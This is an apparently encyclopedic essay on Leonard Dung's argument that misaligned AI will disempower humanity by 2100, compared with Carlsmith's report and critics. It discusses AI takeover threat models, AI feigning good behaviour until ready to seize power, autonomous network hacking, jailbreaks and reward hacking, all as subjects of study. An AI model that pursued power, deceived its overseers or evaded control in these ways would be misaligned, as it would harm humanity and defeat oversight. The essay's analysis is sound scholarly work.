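# Leonard Dung's argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100

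## What does Dung argue, and how does his version differ from Carlsmith's?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will kill off humanity or irreversibly deprive it of its long-term future in some other way. Computer scientists who have warned of this risk include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning. Some philosophers have tried to turn such warnings into arguments with numbered premises. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung (2025) argues from five premises that humans will have permanently lost control of their future to AI by 2100. His argument has a similar outline to an earlier and longer one by Joseph Carlsmith (2021) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

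Dung works mostly on the philosophy of mind, especially consciousness in animals and machines. He received his doctorate from the Ruhr University Bochum in 2023 and was a research fellow at PAIR, the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research in Erlangen-Nuremberg, when the journal *AI & Society* published his paper online in April 2024. The print version followed in 2025.

Dung wrote the paper because the case for extreme risk had mostly been made in blog posts, forum threads and think-tank reports. He credits that work with many of his own ideas, but thought its informality hurt both sides of the debate. Authors seldom set out their reasoning rigorously enough to convince a critical reader. Critics had no fixed version of the argument to answer, and academics aren't rewarded for carefully rebutting forum posts. He thought the resulting criticism was poor on average. So he set out the argument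 for the strong claim, that disempowerment *will* happen, and invited sceptics to say which premise they reject and why.

### The five premises and their terms

In plain words the argument runs as follows.

- P1: By 2100, humanity is able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
- P2: If humanity is able to build such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
- P3: If someone builds such AI, at least some of it will be misaligned.
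- P4: If someone builds misaligned AI with this capability, at least some of that AI will try to disempower humanity.
- P5: If misaligned AI with this capability tries to disempower humanity, it will have succeeded by 2100.
- Conclusion: AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Dung supports P1 with the gains from making AI models larger, P2 with commercial and military incentives and the number of possible builders, P3 with the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its builders intend, and P4 with the usefulness of power for almost any goal. The strength of this support depends a good deal on what the premises mean, and Dung uses several terms in them in special senses.

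*Permanent disempowerment* is any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Extinction is the plainest case. Dung compares the other cases to the situation of chimpanzees, whose survival and way of life depend on what humans want, which chimpanzees can barely influence. People whom AI kept alive in that position would count as disempowered, however comfortable they were. Disempowerment in this sense also requires the AI to use its power, so an AI that could run human affairs but leaves them alone has not disempowered anyone.

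Dung uses *capable* in a stronger sense than is usual in discussions of risk. An AI is capable of something if it would succeed whenever it tried. In his example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him at chess because Carlsen would win if he tried, even though he might choose to lose. On a weaker reading, an AI would be capable of disempowering humanity if it had a non-negligible chance of succeeding. Dung sets that reading aside because he wants a conclusion about what will happen, not just what might. Likewise, *humanity* is capable of building something if it would come into existence once states, companies and individuals put enough effort into building it and not enough into stopping it. P1 therefore means that if humans tried to build such an AI, they would produce one that would disempower humanity if it tried. P2 is the claim that humans will try to build it.

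Dung's defence of P1 distinguishes three grades of AI. *Powerful AI* is superior to humans in some domains that give real power in today's world, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, a more demanding definition than that of the many writers who use the term for AI at roughly the human level. *Superintelligence* is *vastly* superior across the same range, and Dung compares the gap to that between humans and dogs. Every superintelligence is an AGI, and every AGI is a powerful AI. Dung thinks that many kinds of merely powerful AI could disempower humanity, so finding superintelligence far-fetched is not by itself a reason to reject P1.

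An AI is *misaligned* when it is not trying to do what its designers want it to do. If someone asks Carlsen to beat an opponent and he loses on purpose, he is misaligned with that person, but if he plays his best and loses, he is aligned and has merely failed. The definition is broad. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal and so be misaligned to some degree. A broad definition makes P3 easier to accept and P4 harder, because P4 then has to connect a possibly trivial mismatch to an attempt to take over.

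### Validity, and the odd position of P5

Let A be the claim that humanity can build the dangerous AI by 2100, B that someone builds it, C that some of it is misaligned, D that some of the misaligned AI tries to disempower humanity, and E that humanity is disempowered by 2100. The five premises are A (P1), "if A then B" (P2), "if B then C" (P3), "if C then D" (P4) and "if D then E" (P5). A and P2 imply B, B and P3 imply C, and so on to E. Anyone who denies E must therefore reject at least one premise to be consistent.

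Hardly anyone will dispute P5, because saying that an AI is capable of disempowering humanity, in the strong sense used here, means that it would succeed if it tried. Dung admits that the premise is nearly a tautology, and that only the 2100 deadline keeps it from being one. P5 would be false if, for example, someone built the AI in 2097 and it finished its takeover in 2103. Dung thinks this is unlikely, and adds that a takeover soon after 2100 would contradict the argument as stated but wouldn't make it any less important.

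Dung's definitions make P5 easy to accept but P1 harder to establish. Under them, an AI that its operators could switch off, or that armies or other AI systems could stop, was never capable in the sense P1 requires. A reader who expects humanity to win such a contest should therefore accept P5 and deny that AI of the kind in P1 is within reach by 2100. Capability also depends on what the AI is up against. A system that could overrun the world of 2026 might fail against the defences of 2080, so P1 is partly a forecast about the defenders as well as the technology. With the weak sense of "capable", P1 would be easy to grant, but P5 would be uncertain.

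### Reading the premises as probabilities

Dung assigns no probabilities to his premises, but he calls a probabilistic reading natural and encourages readers to supply their own numbers. The probability that all five premises are true together is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because humanity could also lose control in ways the premises don't cover. His main example is deliberate misuse. If many people can build such AI, terrorists or people hoping to rule everyone else may use it against humanity, even if it isn't misaligned. An AI with a 60% chance of defeating humanity also falls outside the premises, because it isn't "capable" in the strong sense, but it might very well win.

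Dung's later commentary, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), treats any argument of this type as one "destruction story" among several. One could estimate the probability of each story and add them up, conditioning the estimates so that no scenario counts twice, but one might still miss a story. Overestimating an input such as P3 would make the lower bound too high.

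P2 to P5 are conditionals, and this matters for the arithmetic. The figures to multiply are conditional probabilities:

Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given B) × Pr(D given C) × Pr(E given D).

P3's probability is therefore the probability that, in a world where someone has already built AI capable of disempowering humanity, some of that AI is misaligned. This differs from the probability that the sentence "if B then C" is true as a logician would read it. In elementary logic, such a sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so using its probability always pushes the risk estimate up. For example, if A has a probability of 0.5, and B has a probability of 0.5 given A, then "if A then B" is true in the half of cases where A fails and in the quarter where both hold, which makes 0.75. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.75 gives 0.375, but the chance that A and B both hold is only 0.25.

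The numbers in this example are invented, and neither Dung nor anyone else defends them. A reader gives P1 a probability of 0.9, P2 0.8, P3 0.7, P4 0.4 and P5 0.95, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have come true. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.19. A friend who agrees about everything except P4, which she puts at 0.8, gets about 0.38. Doubling any one figure doubles the result, but only a figure of 0.5 or lower can be doubled. If the first reader became certain of P5, the result would rise only from 0.19 to 0.20. When two people disagree widely about the conclusion, the cause is therefore usually the premise that one of them trusts least. A reader can also be confident in each premise without being confident that all five are true, since five figures of 0.9 multiply to 0.59.

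### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith had already made an argument of this kind, with his own probabilities. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain by holding power over people. His six premises cover the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

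| Premise, for 2070 | Probability | Nearest of P1 to P5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | P1 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | P2 |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | P3 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | P4 |
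| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | P1 and P5, through the word "capable" |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | none |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fully fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but left the report's six original figures unchanged. He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. Using the lowest and highest values that seemed reasonable to him gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

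Carlsmith also lists problems with the method that apply equally to anyone who assigns probabilities to P1 to P5. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower its final probability. As a check, he redid the calculation with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

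Thorstad treats Dung's argument as a related presentation of Carlsmith's. That is fair for the outline, but the details differ in ways that affect how a reader should assess each step.

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his date so that he and many of his readers could expect to see the outcome. Dung chose 2100 because he wanted a year late enough to make P1 plausible and early enough that children born now would probably be alive for it. Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise his probability estimates, so the different dates explain some of the gap between his 10 percent and Dung's unqualified claim that AI will disempower humanity.

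A larger difference concerns agency. Dung's definition of powerful AI covers only the first property of an APS system and leaves out planning and strategic awareness. He still relies on them when he uses the verb "try", since a system that cannot pursue a goal cannot try to take over. In a footnote, he says that agency is a matter of degree, that more of it may emerge as models improve at long-term planning, and that there are incentives to build it in deliberately. Carlsmith addresses the doubt about agency in a separate premise, his second, to which he gives a probability of 80 percent. Most of the remaining 20 percent is for a future in which collections of specialised tools do the work and there is little need for an AI that plans and understands power. A reader who finds that future likely can lower the probability of Carlsmith's second premise, but has to work out whether to lower P1,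 P2 or P4 in Dung's argument.

Carlsmith's 40 percent for his third premise also doesn't carry over to P3. It is the probability that building systems that avoid one kind of misalignment, unintended power-seeking, is much harder than building systems that merely look good enough to deploy. P3 covers any mismatch with the designers' wishes, and it is true if even one of the dangerous systems built by 2100 has such a mismatch. Someone who finds Carlsmith's figure about right should probably give P3 a much higher probability and P4 a correspondingly lower one.

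Carlsmith then treats scale as a separate question. The harm must first exceed a trillion dollars, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and then grow until nearly everyone has permanently lost power. He gives that growth only a 40 percent chance, because the world might respond effectively after the first disasters. He also counts the effects of AI systems in aggregate, so no single system has to disempower humanity alone. Dung has no separate premise about scale. An AI that does terrible damage but is then defeated doesn't count as capable in his sense. His paper discusses such an AI only as a warning that might lead to a ban, an objection he considers under P2.

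Carlsmith also treats catastrophe as a further step after disempowerment. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He gives a 5 percent chance that losing power to AI would not be one, for instance because the AI systems created a good future. Dung's argument ends at disempowerment, and he discusses how bad that would be only afterwards. Someone who would welcome AI successors can therefore accept his conclusion without agreeing that disempowerment would be bad.

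The support for the first two premises also differs, as Dung points out. On whether the dangerous systems are feasible, he says Carlsmith relies on second-order evidence, meaning evidence about what informed people believe, such as surveys. Carlsmith does say that his 65 percent estimate comes from his own forecast, expert opinion and his colleagues' investigations, none of which he argues for in the report. Dung argues directly from the performance of AI models. On whether anyone will build such systems, Dung says that Carlsmith discusses only incentives, whereas he himself adds that many different actors will be able to build them. That is accurate for Carlsmith's second premise, though Carlsmith does discuss the number of actors and their uneven caution later, in connection with deployment.

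### Starting from survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways, and remark that negating any of Dung's premises also yields a survival story. In "technical plateau", the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI, which denies P1. "Cultural plateau" is a worldwide ban on such AI, which denies P2. In "alignment", the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity. Indifference to people is enough, as with an AI that cares only about obscure mathematics. This story therefore denies P3 if the AI wants what its designers want, and P4 if it wants something else that leaves people alone. In "oversight", humans reliably detect and disable hostile systems. This denies P1 rather than P5, because an AI that humans can reliably disable isn't capable in Dung's sense. The stories don't match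 Dung's premises exactly, because Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count people whom AI keeps in a kind of wildlife refuge as survivors, while Dung would call them disempowered. They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each has an even chance, the result is 6.25 percent. Dung, whose 2025 commentary replied to the journal version of their paper, objects that this yields an upper bound, since there may be survival stories that nobody has thought of. His example is a world where many superhuman AI systems hold one another in check, so that none can take over. Cappelen and colleagues accept this and are happy to add such a world as a fifth story, but they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much.

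## Can AI able to overpower humanity be built by 2100, and will it be?

P1 combines two claims, that AI with superior cognitive abilities would have the power to take over and that humans can build such AI by 2100. Dung mostly argues for the second. His case for the first is short, and AI progress since he wrote has tested it far less.

### From superior thinking to power

Humans control the conditions in which other mammals live, and Dung thinks this is plausibly because humans have better cognitive capacities. He infers that any kind of being sufficiently superior to humans in sufficiently many important domains would normally be able to disempower them. This principle is hard to deny because "sufficiently" leaves open how much superiority is needed and in how many domains. A sceptic will ask whether merely powerful AI, as opposed to AGI, would be superior enough.

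Dung then lists advantages AI would have simply because it is software. Signals travel orders of magnitude faster in computers than in neurons. AI doesn't tire, and AI systems can exchange information constantly and almost instantly. They are also easy to copy. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone with enough chips to train a powerful AI could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky bases an argument on how numerous AIs could be. He imagines highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth and multiplying fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Anyone who would worry about them, he argues, should also worry about AI without bodies.

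Powerful AI might also speed up AI research, with each generation helping to design a better one. Dung's argument doesn't require an "intelligence explosion", since slower improvement would also be enough. Finally, people may hand control to AI themselves. Companies have already connected language models to the internet, and some people want to give AI access to military equipment. An AI with internet access could spread copies of itself, and then nobody could just switch it off.

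These points make it likely that a sufficiently advanced AI would be a formidable opponent, but P1 requires one that would win. The comparison with other mammals is weak support for that, because those animals didn't design humans, couldn't inspect or retrain them, and had no machines of their own to use against them. Dung considers no objection to this part of P1. He writes that it seems clear to him that sufficiently intelligent AI, able to multiply and coordinate, could disempower humanity, then turns to whether humans can build it.

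### Can humans build it by 2100?

In 2024 Dung based his answer on the hypothesis that the methods behind GPT-4, then a leading language model, would lead to AGI with moderate changes at most. His main evidence was scaling. A model's scale consists of the number of its adjustable parameters, the amount of training data, and the compute used in training. Researchers had found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in each of these, as long as the other two aren't limiting it. The error is roughly proportional to X^(−b), where X is the quantity that grows and b is a small positive constant, so each tenfold increase in X cuts the error by about the same proportion.

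These scaling laws only cover text prediction, and no similar law predicts when a model will learn to plan or do science. For those abilities, Dung relied on AI's track record. Performance on virtually all interesting benchmarks had risen with scale, and new abilities had appeared, such as learning a task from a few examples. The gap between GPT-1 and GPT-4 also seemed larger to him than the one between GPT-4 and human-level reasoning. He argued that it would be quite a coincidence if progress stopped just short of the human level.

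Dung took his estimate of available compute from a 2020 projection by Ajeya Cotra, which extended the trends of falling computing prices and rising spending on training. Cotra estimated that the compute available for the largest training runs would grow by a factor of about ten billion between 2025 and 2100, doubling roughly every two and a quarter years. Dung also argued that if scaling was not enough, there was plenty of room for other breakthroughs, because the time left until 2100 was longer than the whole history of AI research since 1956.

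Critics of this approach think language models lack some ingredient of intelligence that scale can't supply, such as causal models of the world, a body, the ability to combine familiar parts into new wholes, or the ability to learn from little data. Dung replied that existing models already had versions of most of these. Trained models pick up new tasks quickly, for example, and nobody knows how to compare their training data fairly with everything a child takes in while growing up. He said it was up to the critics to name a precise capacity and explain why it wouldn't emerge. He accepted another objection, that a nuclear war or similar collapse could halt technological progress, and told readers to lower their confidence in P1 by however likely they think that is.

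By late 2026 the evidence on feasibility had become much stronger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The report also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which comes close to Dung's definition of AGI. Its main evidence is an estimate by the AI evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

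Forecasts of this kind change a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that their group, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025. In July they revised this to about 75 percent. By November they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. But P1 doesn't depend on humans building such AI by 2027 or 2028. Even if those dates are four decades too early, humans could still build it well before 2100. Short timelines also make Dung's concession about nuclear war matter less, since civilisation has less time to collapse first.

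AI has also improved at hacking, one of the domains that Dung thinks confer real power. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute.

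The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These caveats matter little for whether powerful AI can be built, but much more for whether it could take over, because it would then face people and machines trying to stop it. Defenders also react to news like this. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

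### A rising threshold

In an April 2024 exchange about Dung's paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Matthew Barnett objected that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. He argued that inventing a gun doesn't make someone very powerful if other people can have guns too, and that being very smart doesn't confer overwhelming power in a world full of very smart agents. Barnett nevertheless expected rapid progress in AI. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists him as a researcher at Epoch AI who expected AI to transform the economy within 10 to 15 years.

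Barnett applied this to Dung's suggestion that small groups of ordinary citizens might build such AI and deliberately use it against humanity. He argued that large companies and governments will build it long before small groups can. By the time small groups catch up, either humanity will already have lost control or the world will contain many advanced AI systems with a stake in preventing a takeover.

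Dung called these very good points but still maintained that every later AGI, and not just the first, must either avoid catastrophic misalignment or be stopped by the AGIs that already exist. Whether existing AGIs can stop a misaligned one depends on how well aligned they are and on whether attack is easier than defence. He accepted that this might work out, but it did not seem "very safe" to him.

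The reply is sound as a warning about risk, but it concedes a good deal as a defence of P1, because an AI that other systems would stop was never capable in Dung's sense. Dung later co-wrote a paper that helps Barnett, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025), which doubts that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else. It argues that a very advanced AI might overwhelm rivals who have today's AI, but not rivals who are only slightly behind. Leads are hard to keep, because states can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the project. The paper is about one state's power over another, so its argument applies to AI and humanity only if the rival systems stay on humanity's side. If those systems joined the attacker, or slowly took power themselves, having many of them would not protect humanity.

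P1 is therefore best supported if one system, or several working together, pulls far ahead before anyone else has a comparable defence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics.

### Why would anyone build it?

Dung gives two reasons for P2. The first is incentives. AI that can do most human work would be worth an almost unlimited amount of money, and military rivals can't easily let each other get ahead. If the most powerful AI they can get would be able to overthrow humanity, companies and states have reason to build it even if nobody wants it to have that ability.

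His other reason is that many groups could eventually build AGI. New algorithms are hard to keep secret, and compute gets cheaper roughly exponentially. Once one laboratory can build AGI, other companies and governments will soon be able to as well, and eventually so will ordinary citizens. If AGI needs no further algorithmic advances, cheaper hardware would make it feasible even if AI research stopped. Ideas do seem to have spread quickly so far. As of December 2026, the best models that anyone can download are only months behind the strongest public ones.

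An invented example shows how much the number of groups able to build such AI matters. Suppose each group has a 5 percent chance of building it, independently of the others. With 5 groups, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. With 50 groups, it is about 92 percent. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, since a strict treaty or a frightening accident could lower every group's chance at once.

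Barnett's objection weakens this argument too. If the fiftieth group builds its AGI when many stronger systems already exist, that AGI may not be capable of disempowering anyone. P2 would then depend mostly on what a few leading states and companies do.

Dung answers three objections to P2:

- **Nuclear weapons.** International agreements have helped to keep states from using them, so perhaps agreements could stop dangerous AI. Dung replies that states have used nuclear weapons, have come close to using them again several times, and have spread them to more countries. A ban on AI would also be harder to agree on and enforce. Nuclear weapons need large projects that outsiders can monitor, they contribute little to economic growth, and nobody doubts that they are dangerous. He could have added that P2 is about building, and states did build the bombs.
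- **Self-interest.** Nobody wants to lose everything to AI, so nobody should want to build it. Dung replies that the danger is neither obvious nor certain, and that among many builders some will badly underestimate it.
- **Warning signs.** A weaker AI might try to take over, fail, and frighten humanity into stopping. Dung replies that the incentives and the many builders would remain. The warning might also never come, either because capabilities jump suddenly or because an AI able to do great damage would also be able to see that it should wait.

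### Would states do better to pause?

Dung's answer about self-interest leaves open what states would do if they understood the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between two states. Dung is one of the paper's seven authors.

Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which ruins both sides. This figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins runs no such risk, which is a generous assumption.

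A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Losing control costs C, which can be greater than 1. The last ingredient, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint decides who wins. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

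C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

If two states are evenly matched (q = 0.5), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows how these and similar figures produce the paper's four "strategic worlds".

| World | Stable outcome | Example, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 |
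|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Even match, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Even match, C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Even match, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning, C between 1.4 and 3.6 |

A government that thinks losing control would be as bad as winning would be good (C = 1) should therefore race in the evenly matched case. A government that thinks losing control would be ten times as bad (C = 10) should pause whatever its rival does. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so greater uncertainty strengthens the case for restraint, as does a smaller advantage for the winner.

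Governments act on what they *believe* about C. Roussel and colleagues think governments are growing more concerned, and point to the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But Roussel and colleagues also say the room for a moratorium is currently limited.

Even a successful moratorium in this game would not make P2 false unless it lasted until 2100. When both states pause, one of them still eventually gets superintelligence, but safely. The pause lowers the probability that the AI is misaligned, which is the subject of P3.

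The game also doesn't answer the many-actors argument. It has only two players, which the paper justifies by pointing out that chips and talent are concentrated in a few places, but Dung's original argument was that this concentration won't last. The paper predicts that adding players would shrink the range of cases in which pausing is rational. It also assumes that the race ends with the first superintelligence, so nobody builds a second. If Barnett is right that only the leaders count, two players may be a fair simplification. But on his account, latecomers are harmless because the leaders have their own AI, and a long pause would stop the leaders from building it while compute kept getting cheaper for everyone else.

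Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view of the race without a formal model. They argue that it is a stag hunt, where mutual restraint is best for both sides but each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this view overrates the benefits of winning, overlooks the gains from cooperation, and underrates the dangers of a race, which include nuclear instability and preventive war as well as misaligned AI. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they did not think a race was under way, and they warned that racing could create the opponent it was meant to beat.

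They are less hopeful about enforcement. They think states could threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, but that this would probably slow progress without permanently stopping it. They expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually let developers go beyond the current frontier without large data centres, leaving no obvious target to watch or attack. This argument is close to Dung's original case for P2.

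Some of the people building AI now want to slow its development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project made tentative proposals for domestic regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block risky training and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants one that lasts until alignment and security are in much better shape.

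These proposals weaken the claim that competition leaves the leaders no choice. But a delay of months or even years barely changes how likely such AI is to be built by 2100, and Christiano's pause would end once building it looked safe. If such measures reduce the danger, it will mainly be by giving researchers more time to work out how to give AI the goals they intend.

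## Will some of that AI have goals its designers did not want?

More time for research helps only if researchers can solve the problem of giving AI the goals its designers intend. Dung defends P3 by arguing that this problem is hard, that it gets harder as AI improves, and that every developer would have to solve it.

### From possible to likely

The intelligence that matters for taking control is the ability to achieve goals, and Dung thinks an AI could be excellent at this while having almost any goal. This makes misalignment possible, and to argue that it is also likely, he turns to what designers have to do.

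Designers have to specify the AI's goals. Human goals are many, complicated and perhaps inconsistent, so any explicit list will leave out something people care about, and an AI that follows the list will neglect it. Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Designers also have to make sure that the AI keeps to the intended goals in situations unlike those in its training. They can't test every situation, since there is no limit to the texts that a language model might receive. Existing systems fail in both ways, and designers often fix them only after long trial and error.

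Dung expects advanced AI to be harder to check. People who ask an AGI for new scientific results may not be able to tell whether its papers contain discoveries or deliberate falsehoods. An AI that meant to take over would also have a reason to behave well until it was ready. Designers would have to succeed on the first try rather than by trial and error, because nobody could repair the AI after it had taken over.

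The points about pretence and the first try assume that the AI already aims to take control, which is the subject of P4. P3 doesn't depend on them. The lack of a second try affects how dangerous misalignment is, but not whether it occurs. If designers built a mildly misaligned AI with the power to take over, then noticed the fault and corrected it, P3 would still be true because they would have built misaligned AI.

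The number of builders matters for P3 because a single failure makes it true. Suppose 20 groups each build one AI capable of disempowering humanity, and each succeeds or fails at aligning it independently of the others. For a 90 percent chance that all 20 succeed, each group needs about a 99.5 percent chance of success, because 0.995^20 is about 0.90. With 100 groups, each needs about 99.9 percent.

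### Builders who want control

Dung adds that some of the many builders will give their AI dangerous goals on purpose. This point belongs to the separate argument from misuse. It doesn't support P3, because an AI that tries to seize power for its designers is aligned with them.

Even as a separate argument, the possibility of misuse supports only part of Dung's conclusion. If terrorists used AI to kill everyone, humanity would be permanently disempowered. But if a dictator used obedient AI to rule everyone else, some humans would still determine the future, so humanity wouldn't be disempowered in Dung's sense.

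If a user tricks a model into doing something its designers trained it to refuse, the model is arguably misaligned, because it is no longer trying to do what the designers want.

Dung returned to misuse in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), written with the philosopher Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They point out that nobody can carry out a long plan with an AGI that doesn't do what they ask, so a catastrophe through deliberate misuse seems to require AGI that is fairly well aligned with someone. Simon Friederich had argued that fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, so aligning AGI creates the risk of misuse by definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. In principle, designers could align it with everyone whose interests count morally, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm.

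Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative, but conclude that in practice some influential alignment techniques, when they work, probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. One standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. RLHF makes the model more useful, including to people with bad aims. A little further training can also undo a model's safe behaviour, and designers, or anyone who steals the model, can use the same techniques to give it new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more hope for social measures, such as easing the race between developers, which could reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. A reader who lowers P3 because alignment is going well should therefore raise the probability of misuse, so the total risk falls by less than the product of the five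 premises does.

### Would a superintelligence be moral?

Some philosophers doubt that a very intelligent AI could have just any goal. The usual example of an AI with an arbitrary goal is Nick Bostrom's imagined superintelligence, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system superior to humans in all other reasoning could also evaluate whether its goals make sense, and should recognise that maximising paperclips doesn't. Peter Railton suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, and cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He argues that moral sensitivity may be hard to remove from a superintelligence without damaging the rest of its intelligence, though he doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral.

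Dung replies that an AGI could be able to reason about ethics without being motivated to act on that reasoning. It could write better ethics papers than any human and still not care about ethics. His *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) argues this more fully, defending Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips would be able to reconsider that goal, but changing it would probably mean fewer paperclips, so the AI would normally have no reason to change it. Humans seem to revise their final goals, but Dung answers that their truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, or that humans and AI may differ in this respect.

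Olle Häggström has described an argument from metaethics that a superintelligence would be moral. Suppose there are objective moral truths, as *moral realism* holds, and a superintelligence would know them. Suppose also that the strong form of *moral internalism* is true, so that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The superintelligence would then be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

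Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it offers any protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Imagine a professor who writes brilliantly about moral duty but feels no inclination to act on it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor's statements are sincere moral judgements. They would likewise have to deny that an AI was sincere if it called killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips.

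This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees morality. But Railton's claim is about what is likely, so Dung also needs evidence about how AI acquires its goals. He takes it from reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a system towards whatever earns a numerical reward. Developers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. Dung admits that nobody knows whether training on just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, or how far the point applies to other kinds of training.

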